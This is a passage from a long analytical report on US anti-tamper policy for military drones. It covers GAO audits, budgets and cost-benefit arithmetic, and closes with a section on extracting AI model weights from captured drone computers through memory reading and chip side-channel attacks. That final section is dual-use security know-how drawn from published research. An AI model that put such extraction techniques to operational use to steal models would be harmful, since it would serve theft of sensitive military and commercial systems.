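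The sample shows what could go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often problems occurred. It may also have made the Pentagon look better than a random sample would have. The department had supplied some of the names as programmes with experience of the policy, and such a list was less likely to include managers who had never heard of it.

Under the guidance, a technology was critical if its compromise would reduce combat effectiveness, shorten the weapon's useful life or significantly change the programme's direction. People could interpret this definition very differently. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another treated a whole system as a single critical technology, and the agency split it into about 15.

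Listing too many critical technologies wastes money, but a manager who lists none leaves the weapon unprotected. One manager told the auditors that a weapon needed no anti-tamper protection because none of its critical technologies were classified. The manager had misread the policy, which also covered unclassified technologies. In a footnote, GAO gave the programme office's estimate that US forces had already lost 30 of these systems in military operations. The Pentagon had also reported that foreigners were trying to reverse engineer the technology.

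Nobody was in a good position to catch such mistakes. In 2001 the department had asked programmes whether they had identified critical technologies or applied protection. Some did not reply, nobody checked the answers it received, and the executive agent had no plans to update the information. Managers who found nothing critical had to record that in writing, but one military official said they did not need their service's anti-tamper representative to agree.

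Many managers did not know about the help available to them. The Pentagon had written a handbook for them, but it contained classified information, so officials had to confirm that an office could store it safely before sending a copy. Many of the officials interviewed did not know that the Defense Intelligence Agency would assess a system's critical technologies on request.

Most programmes had no separate budget for anti-tamper protection. Protection added an estimated $31 million, or 10 percent, to the cost of one receiver upgrade, and officials feared that the biggest customer would have to buy fewer receivers. Another programme needed $56 million more, also a 10 percent increase. Its manager asked for separate funding and did not plan to attempt any protection until it arrived.

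In a third programme, the contractor proposed $35 million of protection. The programme office rejected some of the techniques and signed a contract change worth $12.5 million. The contractor also estimated that protection might add $3,372 to the price of each unit in later production. Officials said the work had contributed to a six-month delay.

Cutting the proposal by almost two-thirds may have been sensible, since a contractor has an interest in selling extra layers, but it may also have removed a layer the weapon needed. The audit does not settle this, and the cost figures alone are not enough to tell whether the manager was careful.

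The highest estimate was $87 million to protect two technologies, half of it for tests. Doing the work properly might take five years, and the programme planned to start the work only if it got approval to export the weapon. Another programme had just received permission to begin development when the policy appeared, and its officials thought it was too late to comply. They obtained an interim waiver and also planned to add protection only for export. In both cases, a weapon captured from US forces would have had less protection than one captured from an ally.

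One programme could not copy the anti-tamper techniques that a similar programme used, so it tried a general-purpose coating instead, which made the system malfunction. The national laboratory's remedy also failed, but the contractor's own coating and other methods then worked.

A second programme also had trouble with a coating. The team applying it had not coordinated with the teams building the rest of the system, so nobody found the problem until just before production. The programme got a temporary waiver to test the weapon without the coating.

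In a third case, the manager needed a technique for very small internal components. Researchers had expected to finish it in 2002, but by the time of the audit this had slipped to 2006. The Pentagon let the programme use guards and a locked room in the meantime. Officials admitted that this was less reliable than anti-tamper protection. It also would not protect a drone that had crashed in Iran.

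The programmes with large cost rises or delays had often started anti-tamper work late, when any change to a weapon is expensive, so these troubles are not an argument against anti-tamper protection itself. The late starts were partly due to the policy, which in 1999 began to apply to many programmes already halfway through development.

The auditors made five recommendations, and the department accepted four, with some changes to the wording. It resisted a central review of the technologies each programme had identified as critical, and proposed a standard process for managers instead. The auditors replied that a standard process would not reveal whether two programmes had treated the same technology differently. The department also wrote that the executive agent's funding was enough for "only" the "most basic" research, development and implementation.

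### The 2008 follow-up

The Senate asked for a second audit, which ran from January 2007 to January 2008. The auditors spoke to 14 programme offices. Seven were considering or applying anti-tamper protection, and the auditors questioned these in detail. The other seven were not on any of the department's lists of such programmes. Including them improved on the first audit because the auditors could hear from managers whom the policy might have missed.

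GAO found that the department had not fully carried out any of the recommendations GAO made in 2004. The department had, however, produced a guidebook with a checklist, a searchable spreadsheet of critical technologies, a website and an online course, and it had paid Sandia National Laboratories to study how well different techniques worked. But the spreadsheet relied mainly on an older Pentagon list that GAO had already found to be largely out of date.

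The services disagreed about what counted as critical program information. The Army included only state-of-the-art technologies. The Navy used the term for software and put hardware under "critical technologies". One joint programme also counted companies' proprietary information. An Air Force programme office had spent two years trying different ways to draw up its list of critical program information.

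The Navy was building a database of what each part of the department had identified as critical, which might have exposed the inconsistencies. The Army contributed to it, but the Missile Defense Agency did not, because its information was too highly classified for the database. The Air Force, which was responsible for anti-tamper policy across the department, did not contribute either, because some of its commands had not agreed to take part.

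Intelligence was another problem. One programme office received contradictory threat assessments and had to decide for itself which to believe. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that wrote these assessments could not complete any for about six months in 2006. One office waited six to nine months for its assessment, a long delay when design decisions cannot wait.

Four of the five programmes that had reached the point of choosing protection struggled to judge how much was enough. Managers had no model for comparing the strength of different techniques and no good way to estimate their cost. One official said that the protection on a critical technology might not stop reverse engineering. Another programme office thought that meeting the National Security Agency's rules for securing information systems would be enough. Those rules overlap with anti-tamper protection, but meeting them does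 not guarantee that a weapon can resist tampering by someone who has physical possession of it. That office had not known that specialist help was available and had not consulted the team that checks anti-tamper measures.

The audit also casts doubt on the milestone decision authority as a safeguard. This official can overrule a programme manager, but that power is of little use if nobody raises anti-tamper protection, and some officials said that reviewers did not always ask programmes about it.

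The main new recommendation was that the department issue formal direction on how to carry out the policy, with agreed definitions. One service's anti-tamper representative had told the auditors that managers might disregard the memoranda because they were so broad. The department refused, saying that the under secretary for intelligence was already updating the rules on critical program information and that a manual with a section on anti-tamper protection would follow. It said it had begun that process in 1999 but gave no date for finishing. It did agree to give managers more tools, including a classified set of standard guidelines.

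Both audits examined how managers applied the policy. Neither judged whether the protection on any weapon was sufficient, and the 2008 report states this limit outright. The auditors did not test the protection by trying to defeat it, so a programme's paperwork or its difficulties with coatings might not reflect how strong its protection was.

### What the 2015 directive changed

On September 4, 2015, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the Department of Defense directive on anti-tamper protection, which cancelled the 1999 and 2001 memoranda. The directive gave the auditors most of what they had asked for, nearly eight years after the department turned them down.

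The directive deals with several of the problems the auditors had found. Each service and agency must have an office responsible for anti-tamper budgets and management. The Air Force must compare anti-tamper plans from across the department and report any conflict to the stealth committee and the milestone decision authority. By comparing plans, the Air Force might notice if one service was protecting a radio that another was leaving unprotected. It must also confirm that a weapon containing critical program information meets its anti-tamper requirements before export.

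The services must now have people outside a programme evaluate its protection. This is probably the most useful change, because managers had struggled to tell how much protection was enough and had good reason to hope that theirs was. But each service arranges the evaluations of its own programmes, using Air Force guidelines, so the evaluators may not be independent of the service that wants the weapon.

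The directive also covers weapons that the Pentagon buys quickly to meet urgent needs in the field, which matters for cheap drones because they may go from idea to combat in a couple of years. But it applies only to weapons that contain critical program information. The Pentagon doesn't count unmodified commercial parts as critical program information, so a manager might reasonably conclude that a simple LUCAS had none. That could change once the drone carried software for choosing its own actions, and someone would have to reassess it.

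The directive leaves plenty of room for judgement. Services must apply "cost-effective, risk-based protections", and anti-tamper protection only "when warranted". In 2007 the department had considered a stricter rule, which would have required programmes to protect critical technologies unless the milestone decision authority waived the requirement in writing. The directive has no such clause. A written waiver would at least have recorded who accepted the risk. Under the adopted wording, a manager may not need a waiver, because protection can be judged unwarranted in the first place.

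### The rules in 2026

The 2015 directive is still in force. The Department of War's *DoW Directives* lists no change to it since December 2020, when responsibility moved to the under secretary for research and engineering. The department's *DoW Instructions* still includes the 2015 instruction on critical program information and a 2020 instruction on protecting technology and programmes, last changed in May 2021.

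The Air Force's 2022 rules combine that 2020 instruction with the service's own additions, and they close some of the gaps the auditors found. A manager who thinks a weapon needs no anti-tamper protection must now coordinate with the headquarters office that reviews anti-tamper plans. Prototypes and demonstrations need protection plans. Some of the most secret programmes are exempt from the general protection plan but still need an anti-tamper plan, so the requirement would cover an aircraft as secret as the RQ-170 once was.

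Other parts are less strict. For urgent purchases, engineers may adapt the content, timing and scope of protection to meet the deadline, but they must tell operators about the risks when the weapon enters service. An Air Force protection plan must cover a list of subjects that begins with critical program information and ends with a security database. The words "unless waived by" the decision authority follow the last item, and it is unclear whether they apply to the whole list or only to the database.

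The Pentagon has also been reforming how it buys weapons. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, records that a new process for setting military requirements replaced the old one on January 15, 2026. The department also revised its main instruction on weapons buying on April 8. The 2020 instruction requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to ensure that requirements set under the old process include anti-tamper needs. The new process may well have kept that duty, but the instruction still refers to the old one. If the duty has lapsed, managers could again add protection late, which caused much of the expense in 2004.

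### Do programmes comply?

Some evidence suggests that people inside the Pentagon take the policy seriously. The Department of Defense anti-tamper office scheduled a three-day conference for April 2026 to mark 25 years of its work. Woods's briefing also shows officials trying to fix the policy's oldest fault, its inconsistent definitions of "critical program information". By 2023, more than 100 rules issued by the department and its services used the term. Some used a definition from 2008, others used the one from 2015, and a few had their own. Woods proposed a single definition and a flowchart for applying it.

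This is roughly the same problem that produced the list of 400 technologies two decades earlier. A service could follow all its rules and still protect different things than another service did.

None of these documents reports how many programmes have an approved anti-tamper plan, how many evaluations found serious weaknesses or how often officials accepted those weaknesses and went ahead. Secrecy only partly explains these omissions. A captor would learn very little from knowing that, say, 30 out of 40 programmes had passed their evaluations, although knowing which coating is on which chip would help a lot. In 2004 the auditors published costs, delays and failures without naming any weapon.

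Air Force engineers must also monitor anti-tamper protection on weapons in service and report any tampering. Those reports would be the best evidence of whether the protection works, but they are unlikely to cover captured drones, because the Air Force cannot inspect a Reaper in an Iranian tunnel to see whether its keys were erased in time.

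## Whether capture resistance gets less money and attention than flight performance

The Pentagon publishes some of its spending on anti-tamper protection but almost no results from its checks on that protection. In fiscal 2025 the Air Force, Army and Navy together put $76 million into their public anti-tamper budgets, while the Air Force spent $688 million developing one new type of drone. The gap is consistent with the military neglecting capture resistance in favor of flight performance, but doesn't prove it, because much of the spending on protection is probably elsewhere in the budget and some drones need little protection.

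### The public anti-tamper budgets

Each year the Pentagon sends Congress the R-1, a table that lists its research and development budget line by line. The Air Force, Army and Navy each have a line for anti-tamper protection. The Air Force's is by far the largest because the Air Force runs anti-tamper policy for the whole Defense Department.

The office in charge of anti-tamper policy had about $8 million a year at the time of GAO's first audit. By fiscal 2010 the Air Force's anti-tamper budget line had grown to $45.8 million, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011). In February 2011, about ten months before Iran captured the RQ-170, the Air Force published a plan to cut the line to $35.5 million in fiscal 2012 and about $29 million by 2015.

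The Air Force's anti-tamper budget line was $37.3 million in fiscal 2018 and $32.8 million in 2019, and the service requested $47.2 million for 2020, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The line reached $65.4 million in fiscal 2025. Consumer prices had risen by nearly half since 2010, so the Air Force could buy about as much anti-tamper work in 2025 as in 2010.

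For fiscal 2027 the Air Force has requested $130.6 million, about twice as much as in 2026. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives no reason for the increase. It is probably not a reaction to the lost Reapers, because the department published the table in April 2026, only weeks after the war with Iran began, and officials normally settle most of a budget months before they publish it. Congress can approve a different amount.

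The Air Force uses this money to write policy, train staff, equip laboratories, develop new techniques and evaluate the protection on weapons. In fiscal 2011 it planned to spend $21.3 million, half of the total, on contracts for new technology. It set aside only $4.2 million for verifying protection, divided among the three services and Sandia National Laboratories. By 2019 the Air Force had classified such details, so outsiders can no longer tell how much it spends on checking whether protection works.

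### The budgets beside those of three drones

The table below compares the anti-tamper budget lines with the development budgets of three drones. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is an Air Force programme for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The MQ-25 Stingray is a Navy drone that will refuel other aircraft in flight, and the MQ-9 is the Reaper. The figures for 2024 come from the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) and the rest from the 2026 edition.

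| $ million, by fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper, Air Force | 49.3 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 130.6 |
| Anti-tamper, Army | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Anti-tamper, Navy | 8.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, Air Force | no separate line | 688.5 | 827.3 | 1,373.7 |
| MQ-25 Stingray, Navy (until 2026 under "Unmanned Carrier Aviation") | 275.3 | 251.3 | 314.8 | 513.3 |
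| MQ-9 Reaper, Air Force | 82.4 | 6.8 | 32.6 | 16.7 |

In fiscal 2025 the Air Force spent about $10.50 on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft for every dollar on its anti-tamper line. The ratio is the same in the 2027 request because both budgets roughly doubled. The gap is wider in the Navy, whose anti-tamper line has been below $4 million since 2025. For 2027 the Navy requested almost 150 times as much for the Stingray as for anti-tamper.

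The three anti-tamper lines together made up about five cents of every $100 the Pentagon spent on research and development in 2025. That share would fall to about four cents under the 2027 request, despite the Air Force's increase, because the department wants to more than double its total research and development spending.

The Reaper gives the opposite result. In 2025 the Air Force spent almost ten times as much on its anti-tamper line as on developing the Reaper. This does not show that the Air Force cares more about protecting drones than about flying them, because the Reaper is an old design that needs little further development, while the Collaborative Combat Aircraft is new. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which drone one chooses.

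The Air Force's navigation budget is a fairer comparison, since it also deals with enemy interference. The Air Force is requesting $710.8 million in 2027 to make its positioning and timing systems more resilient and to improve them in other ways, up from $124.2 million in 2026. The 2027 request is more than five times its anti-tamper request. But commanders have more reason to want better navigation, since it helps on ordinary missions too.

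The Air Force also sees value in captured weapons, and in fiscal 2024 it spent $166.9 million on acquiring and exploiting foreign equipment, more than three times its anti-tamper budget line. Foreign weapons can be expensive to obtain, so the ratio does not show that the anti-tamper line was too small.

### Why these comparisons are weak

The anti-tamper budget lines mostly fund shared work, while each weapons programme pays for its own protection. In its 2004 audit, GAO gave an estimate of $87 million for protecting two technologies in one programme, nearly twice the Air Force's entire anti-tamper line in 2010. If the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme spent 5 percent of its 2027 budget on anti-tamper protection, that would be $69 million, and the R-1 would include it only as part of the drone's cost.

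Some anti-tamper spending may be in budgets with other names. The Pentagon's Defense Exportability Program prepares weapons for sale abroad, which can include adding anti-tamper protection. Its funding went from $15 million in 2025 to $507 million in 2026, and the department wants $6 million for 2027. If a fifth of the 2026 money went to anti-tamper protection, that would be more than the three services' combined anti-tamper budget lines for that year.

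Classified spending is a bigger problem. The Air Force has asked for $29.1 billion for classified research and development in 2027, 39 percent of its research and development request. That money probably covers the most secret drones and whatever protects them. Half a percent of it would exceed the Air Force's entire anti-tamper line. The R-1 also leaves out most of what the military pays to buy finished aircraft, so it would not show the cost of fitting a protected processor to each production drone.

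Leaving sensitive parts out of a drone is a form of capture resistance that needs no budget. Omitting a secret radar, for example, may save money. This choice would not appear as spending on capture resistance, although a captor would gain less from that aircraft than from one with a heavily protected radar.

Even a complete figure would not show whether the military spends enough, because capture resistance may need less money than flight performance. Engineers can reuse anti-tamper techniques across weapons. If a $20 million project produces a protected processor that suits forty weapons, the development cost is $500,000 per weapon. A small budget may be enough if the techniques work and managers adopt them.

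### The Predator's unencrypted video

The military's handling of video from its Predator drones is a better-documented example of putting other priorities before security. Enemies intercepted the radio signal carrying the video without capturing a drone, so this is not direct evidence about anti-tamper protection. But officials knew for years that the signal could be intercepted, and some later explained why they had not fixed the problem.

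The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that militants in Iraq had been recording video from Predator drones with programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95. SkyGrabber's makers designed it to save other people's downloads from satellite internet services. A satellite's beam covers a wide area, and every dish in that area receives the same signal. An ordinary subscriber's equipment ignores data meant for other people, but SkyGrabber saved it. The militants could record and watch the Predator's video in the same way because it was unencrypted.

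American forces found drone video on a captured militant's laptop in late 2008 and more on other laptops the following July. Officials said there was no sign that the militants had taken control of any drone.

The government had known about the weakness since the Bosnian war of the 1990s, according to the Journal, but officials had assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to exploit it. Encryption would have raised the Predator's price and delayed it. The manufacturer's communications system was partly proprietary, so standard encryption equipment was hard to add. Some officials worried that encryption would make it harder to share urgent video with other American units and with allies.

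The last reason is a good one, because soldiers under fire benefit from seeing what the drone sees, and a missing key could cut off the video when they most need it. Leaving the video open may have been the right choice in the 1990s, when there were few Predators and intercepting their signals took more skill. But the military still left the video open as the fleet grew and interception tools became cheap. In a second article, the Journal reported that officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had discussed the risk of interception by Russia and China as early as 2004. The military took roughly another decade to finish encrypting the video.

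The case supports the idea that officials put off security when its cost is immediate and the harm from going without it is uncertain. Militants who recognised their own street in a recording would have learned that someone was watching it, but no public evidence shows how often this happened or whether anyone escaped as a result.

### Why a program manager might spend too little

A program manager has to show that a drone meets its targets for range, payload and reliability before officials approve the program's next phase. Test crews can measure all of these in flight, and a drone that falls 200 miles short of its required range has obviously failed. It is much harder to measure how long an unknown laboratory would need to defeat the drone's anti-tamper protection, so perhaps nobody will ever know if that protection would hold for two years instead of the intended six.

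Managers also tend to move on after a few years, and the RQ-170 was lost about six years after its first flight. A manager who cuts protection to stay within budget gets credit immediately, but if an enemy later exploits the drone, a successor will have to deal with it. Because of secrecy, the public is unlikely to connect the damage with the earlier decision.

Even a conscientious manager may spend too little on protection, because other programmes share the benefits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Plover's frequency-hopping radio is also on two other aircraft, and that a captor who learned its hopping rule would force each of the three programmes to spend $50 million on a replacement. Protecting the radio on the Plover costs $20 million and reduces the chance of this by 20 percentage points. The protection would save the Plover's programme an expected $10 million, so it looks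 like a waste to the manager, but it would save the military as a whole an expected $30 million, which makes it worth buying.

If the other two managers leave the radio unprotected and their aircraft also fly over enemy territory, a captor can get the hopping rule from one of those aircraft. Protecting only the Plover would then reduce the risk by much less than 20 points. Each manager therefore has a reason to wait until the others have paid, and all three may end up with no protection even though each would accept a deal in which everyone paid.

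Programs also face pressure to spend too much on protection. Security officials may get the blame for a compromise but do not have to find the money to prevent it, and contractors profit from selling extra layers. Managers who want foreign sales also have a reason to spend, since they may have to protect the weapon to get permission to export it.

The export cases in GAO's first audit are the best evidence for the incentive argument. Some managers planned to add protection only for a foreign sale. Such a sale did not make the technology more valuable, but it required approval from someone who cared about protecting it. Incentives are probably not the whole explanation, since the extra risk of selling a weapon abroad may also have influenced these plans.

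### When protection pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how much a compromise must cost before protection is worth buying. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The military buys 100 drones at $30 million each, a total of $3 billion. Anti-tamper protection adds 10 percent, or $300 million. There is a 30 percent chance that an enemy will capture a drone intact at some point in the fleet's life. A captor is certain to learn something that does serious harm if the drone is unprotected, and protection cuts that chance in half.

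Protection therefore has a 15 percent chance (0.30 × 0.50) of preventing a compromise. To justify spending $300 million on it, a compromise must cost at least $2 billion ($300 million ÷ 0.15). That is the price of about 67 of the drones, so a manager who considered only this fleet would have to believe that a compromise would do as much damage as losing two-thirds of it.

Changing one assumption at a time can move the result a long way.

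| Changed assumption | Protection pays if a compromise costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | $2 billion |
| The military buys 300 drones, not 100 | $6 billion |
| Each drone costs $3 million, not $30 million | $200 million |
| Protection adds 5 percent to the price, not 10 | $1 billion |
| Protection adds 20 percent | $4 billion |
| The chance of an intact capture is 5 percent, not 30 | $12 billion |
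| The chance of an intact capture is 90 percent | $670 million |
| Protection cuts the chance of exploitation by 10 percent, not 50 | $10 billion |
| Protection cuts it by 90 percent | $1.1 billion |

The result for 300 drones is misleading, because a larger fleet would probably lose more aircraft. Protection also has a one-off design cost that doesn't grow with the fleet. If the design cost $50 million and the parts added $500,000 to each drone, protecting 100 drones would cost $100 million, which would be worth spending if a compromise would cost more than about $670 million.

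The two assumptions about the captor matter most and are the hardest to check. The price of a coating is known fairly well once a contractor has made a few, but the chance that a foreign laboratory will defeat it is a guess. A manager who wants to avoid the expense and a security official who wants the protection can each choose a guess that supports their position.

A few likely captures strengthen the case for protection, but dozens can weaken it again because each gives the enemy another chance to defeat it. If the enemy is certain to capture exactly one intact drone, protection is worth buying if a compromise would cost more than $600 million. If the enemy captures five and has a separate 50 percent chance of defeating the protection on each, the chance that all five attempts fail is only about 3 percent, and the compromise would have to cost $9.6 billion. In practice the attempts would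 not be independent, since a captor who lacks the tool to open one processor will fail with the other four for the same reason. The true threshold therefore lies between $600 million and $9.6 billion.

The same calculation works for protection that only delays a captor. If the protection is certain to hold for five years and the chance of an intact capture is still 30 percent, it adds an average of one and a half years of secrecy. To justify a cost of $300 million, each of those years must be worth at least $200 million. Secrecy might be worth that much for a stealth coating that nobody can replace, but it would not be for a radio code that engineers can change in two months.

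The answer can reverse when the drones share technology with other aircraft. Suppose they carry a radar that is also on several hundred fighters, and a compromise would cost the drone fleet $1 billion and the fighters $5 billion. A manager who counted only the drone programme's losses would reject the protection because $1 billion is below the $2 billion threshold, but an official responsible for both fleets would buy it because the combined loss of $6 billion is well above it.

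### When low spending is the right choice

Cheap drones with short lives often need little protection, since many of their parts are commercial and their secrets soon go out of date. LUCAS is a current example, at least in versions without advanced software. Spending ten percent of its $35,000 price on protection would provide only $3,500 per drone, which may not buy much.

But a low price alone doesn't justify leaving such drones unprotected. A thousand of them would cost $35 million, and protection at 10 percent of that would cost $3.5 million. If an enemy was certain to capture one and protection halved the chance of exploitation, protection would pay for itself if a compromise would cost more than $7 million. Software that commands a group of armed drones could easily be worth more than that. The better argument against protecting it is that the enemy would collect many wrecks and probably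 defeat the protection on one of them.

Designers may also have deliberately avoided using sensitive technology in the drone, as some people believe they did with the RQ-170's airframe. In that case, low spending on capture resistance is a result of planning for capture, though this explanation no longer holds once someone adds a modern sensor.

Money may also do more good if it is spent on preventing captures. Suppose the military in the worked example spends its $300 million on better navigation, and this halves the chance of an intact capture from 30 percent to 15. The chance of a compromise falls by 15 percentage points, the same as with anti-tamper protection, but the military also keeps some of the $30 million aircraft it would have lost, so navigation is the better purchase on those numbers. The Air Force's large request for navigation could therefore be a sensible way to reduce the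 harm from captures, even though none of it would help once a drone had been captured.

Extra money may also achieve little if no suitable technique exists yet, as with the very small components in GAO's first audit.

Public evidence is also biased, because outsiders hear about possible failures of anti-tamper protection far more often than successes. Iran displays the drones it captures and boasts about decoding them, but it would not publicize a laboratory's failure to read a processor. The Pentagon would not announce that its protection had worked either, because it might not know, and if it did, it would not want to reveal how.

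The public budgets therefore do not show that the US military spends too little on capture resistance overall. But managers probably underprotect technology that several programmes share, that will stay valuable for many years, or that nobody plans to export. Their incentives favour underprotection in all three cases, and the audits found examples of at least the third.

### What would separate neglect from a sound choice

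The most useful data would be what each programme spends on its own anti-tamper protection, alongside the Pentagon's ratings of how likely a capture is and how much damage a compromise would do. If managers are choosing well, spending should rise with both ratings, and low spending on a drone with low ratings would not count against its manager. If spending depends mainly on whether the weapon is for export, or on how much money the programme has left, low spending looks more like neglect.

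The timing of decisions would also help show whether capture resistance gets less attention. A manager who considers protection early, compares it with leaving the technology out, and records why neither is worthwhile has made a choice that others can examine. There is no such choice to examine when a manager first considers protection just before production and then finds that it costs too much. The Pentagon could count the programmes in each group without naming them.

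Tests by independent specialists could show whether a small budget is adequate. They would try to extract the secrets from a protected drone, and perhaps from several damaged ones, using the tools a foreign laboratory might have. If the protection is meant to delay extraction for six years and they succeed in four months, it is inadequate regardless of what the programme spent. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a foreign laboratory could be more skilled or more patient, but it is better than a manager's estimate.

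Budget cuts may be the clearest test of priorities, because a programme's records would show what its managers gave up when money ran short. It would be unsurprising if they sometimes cut anti-tamper protection, since it is sometimes the least valuable item. But if they cut it in nearly every programme, including those where the Pentagon expected a capture to do the most damage, that would be strong evidence of neglect.

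## Copying an AI model out of captured hardware

A cheap drone that chooses its own actions, as future versions of LUCAS may, runs an AI model on a small onboard computer. The model may have cost far more to develop than the drone cost to build. A perception model identifies and locates objects in camera images. The drone may also work out its position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. To run a model on another machine, a captor needs the model's weights and its structure, which determines which calculations the computer performs and in what order.

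### What Ukraine found in captured Russian drones

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them, a Molniya, which is a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that an operator had programmed it to fly to the station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, without human help.

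Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the same investigation, lists the evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas, and this one belonged to a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are sold to students and start-ups.

Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, and that they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and examine code that showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. Some of the drones had failed to explode and were largely intact. Reporters photographed the computers in two of them, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin. The hardware is therefore well documented, but only Ukrainian officials have described what was stored on it. It is not publicly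 known whether they copied the model's weights, but doing so would have taken minutes if the weights were as easy to read as the images.

Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so its engineers may not have bothered to protect a system that was still experimental. But when a drone is tested over enemy territory and fails to explode, the enemy can recover it.

Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists have found Jetson Orin computers in several other weapons, including a camera-equipped version of the Shahed-136 and the V2U, a strike drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukraine's military intelligence service as saying that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select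 targets". According to Calibre Defence, it can also navigate by comparing its camera's view with images its operators load before the flight.

A weapon that contains a Jetson Orin does not necessarily choose its own targets. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found one in the S-71 Monochrome, a new cruise missile, and its *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the missile might be using AI. The shared hardware still helps Ukraine, because whatever its laboratories learn about getting data out of one Jetson Orin probably applies to the others, and they can buy an identical computer to practise on.

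### How copying a model differs from copying an airframe

A model with five million weights, each stored in two bytes, fits in a ten-megabyte file. A captor who can read the file can copy it perfectly, and the copy will produce the same outputs as the original. Copying the model involves no alloys, manufacturing tolerances or factory, unlike copying the RQ-170. Running the copy requires a suitable computer, which the captor can buy if the drone's designers used a commercial type.

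Capturing one drone also exposes every other drone that runs the same weights. This is partly true of airframes, since measurements of one Reaper's wing apply to every Reaper. But a captor who extracts the model has a working copy of what the whole fleet uses to make decisions, and can run any number of images through it and record the outputs.

The owner does have a remedy, which is to train a new model and load it into the same computers.

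### Encrypted storage and the running model

Encryption can protect the weights while the drone is switched off. To run the model, however, the computer has to multiply camera data by the actual weights, so it normally decrypts them first. The weights are then in usable form in its working memory or processor.

Guards and locked doors keep strangers away from an office computer, but a captor with the drone on a bench can switch it on whenever he wants, feed it images and attach instruments without alerting the owner. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues note in *Leaking at the Edge* that physical access to devices in the field makes possible attacks that are not feasible against machines in a data centre.

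Phone apps were an early example of how an AI model can be protected in storage but exposed when it runs. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 percent) left their models unencrypted. The researchers then ran the apps that encrypted their models, searched the phone's memory for decrypted copies, and extracted models from 66 percent of those apps. Some models had been encrypted several times over but were still readable in memory.

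If that 66 percent held for all 866 apps with encryption, an outsider could copy a model from about 80 percent of all the apps surveyed. The researchers deliberately used simple tools, so a skilled attacker would probably have copied more. The survey is several years old and covers commercial software, so its percentages are poor evidence about weapons today. But the developers' encryption protected a model only until the app needed to use it, and that weakness is not limited to commercial apps.

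The survey also showed that stealing one model can affect many apps, because many developers had bought their models from the same few suppliers. Just 18 of the extracted models affected 347 apps. Similarly, if a military bought the same perception software for several kinds of drone, copying it from one would expose the software used in the others.

Chip makers offer a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area meant to stay private even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Ideally the whole model would run inside this area, but that is often too slow. *MirageNet* (2026), a proposal for protecting models on devices in the field, describes the usual compromise, which keeps the decryption keys inside the protected area and most of the data outside so that the model runs fast enough. The designer can scramble all the weights stored outside, or only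 some of them so that the attacker has to work out which. *MirageNet* assumes in its experiments that the protected area is perfectly secure.

Processing speed matters more on a drone than on most devices. For example, a drone flying at 50 metres a second that took a twentieth of a second to analyse each image would travel 2.5 metres during each analysis. If protection doubled that time, the drone would travel 5 metres, which could make it miss a truck it would otherwise have hit. A program manager would see that loss of accuracy in the first test flight.

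The crew of a drone on a one-way mission could load the decryption key just before launch, into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If the drone crashed and its battery died, the captor would have an encrypted file but no key. This method suits few other weapons. A brief power failure in flight would also erase the key and leave the drone without its model, and the method would fail if the captor reached the drone while its computer was still running.

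### Reading a model from a chip's emissions

A captor who can't find readable weights in storage or memory can try to infer them from side channels such as the chip's radio emissions. Several teams have tested this on small computers like those a drone might carry.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered the structure of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial chip for AI. They recorded the chip's radio emissions while it ran each model and compared them with the emissions from layers whose settings they knew. Across 18 published models, they identified an average of 99.91 percent of the settings correctly, and the errors were small, such as reporting 963 units for a layer that had 965. Nelson puts the cost of the equipment at "many thousands of dollars", which is trivial for a state.

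The work took about three hours for each layer. A model with 28 layers would take three and a half days, and the largest in the test, with 242, would take a month. The researchers also assumed that an attacker could run their own models on the device, which a well-designed military computer might prevent.

The method does not recover the weights, so it would not give a captor a working copy of the model. The captor may not even learn much new from it, because developers often start from a published structure and train it on their own data, so that the secret is mainly in the weights.

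In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two computers in Nvidia's Jetson family. Their test model used a version of the EfficientNet design, which is widely used for image recognition. They recovered 9,564 numbers from the model's first two layers on the older computer, the Jetson Nano, and 316 from the first layer on the newer Jetson Orin Nano.

The results differ mainly because of how each computer handled the weights. The Nano's calculations let the researchers test guesses for one weight at a time, and each weight had about 35,000 possible values. The Orin Nano stored weights less precisely, with only 256 possible values each, but beyond the first layer it combined four weights in a single step. An attacker therefore has to guess all four together, from more than four billion combinations. The researchers suggested ways to reduce that number but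 had not shown that they worked in deeper layers. The Russian drones carried computers from the Orin generation, so the weaker result is more relevant to them.

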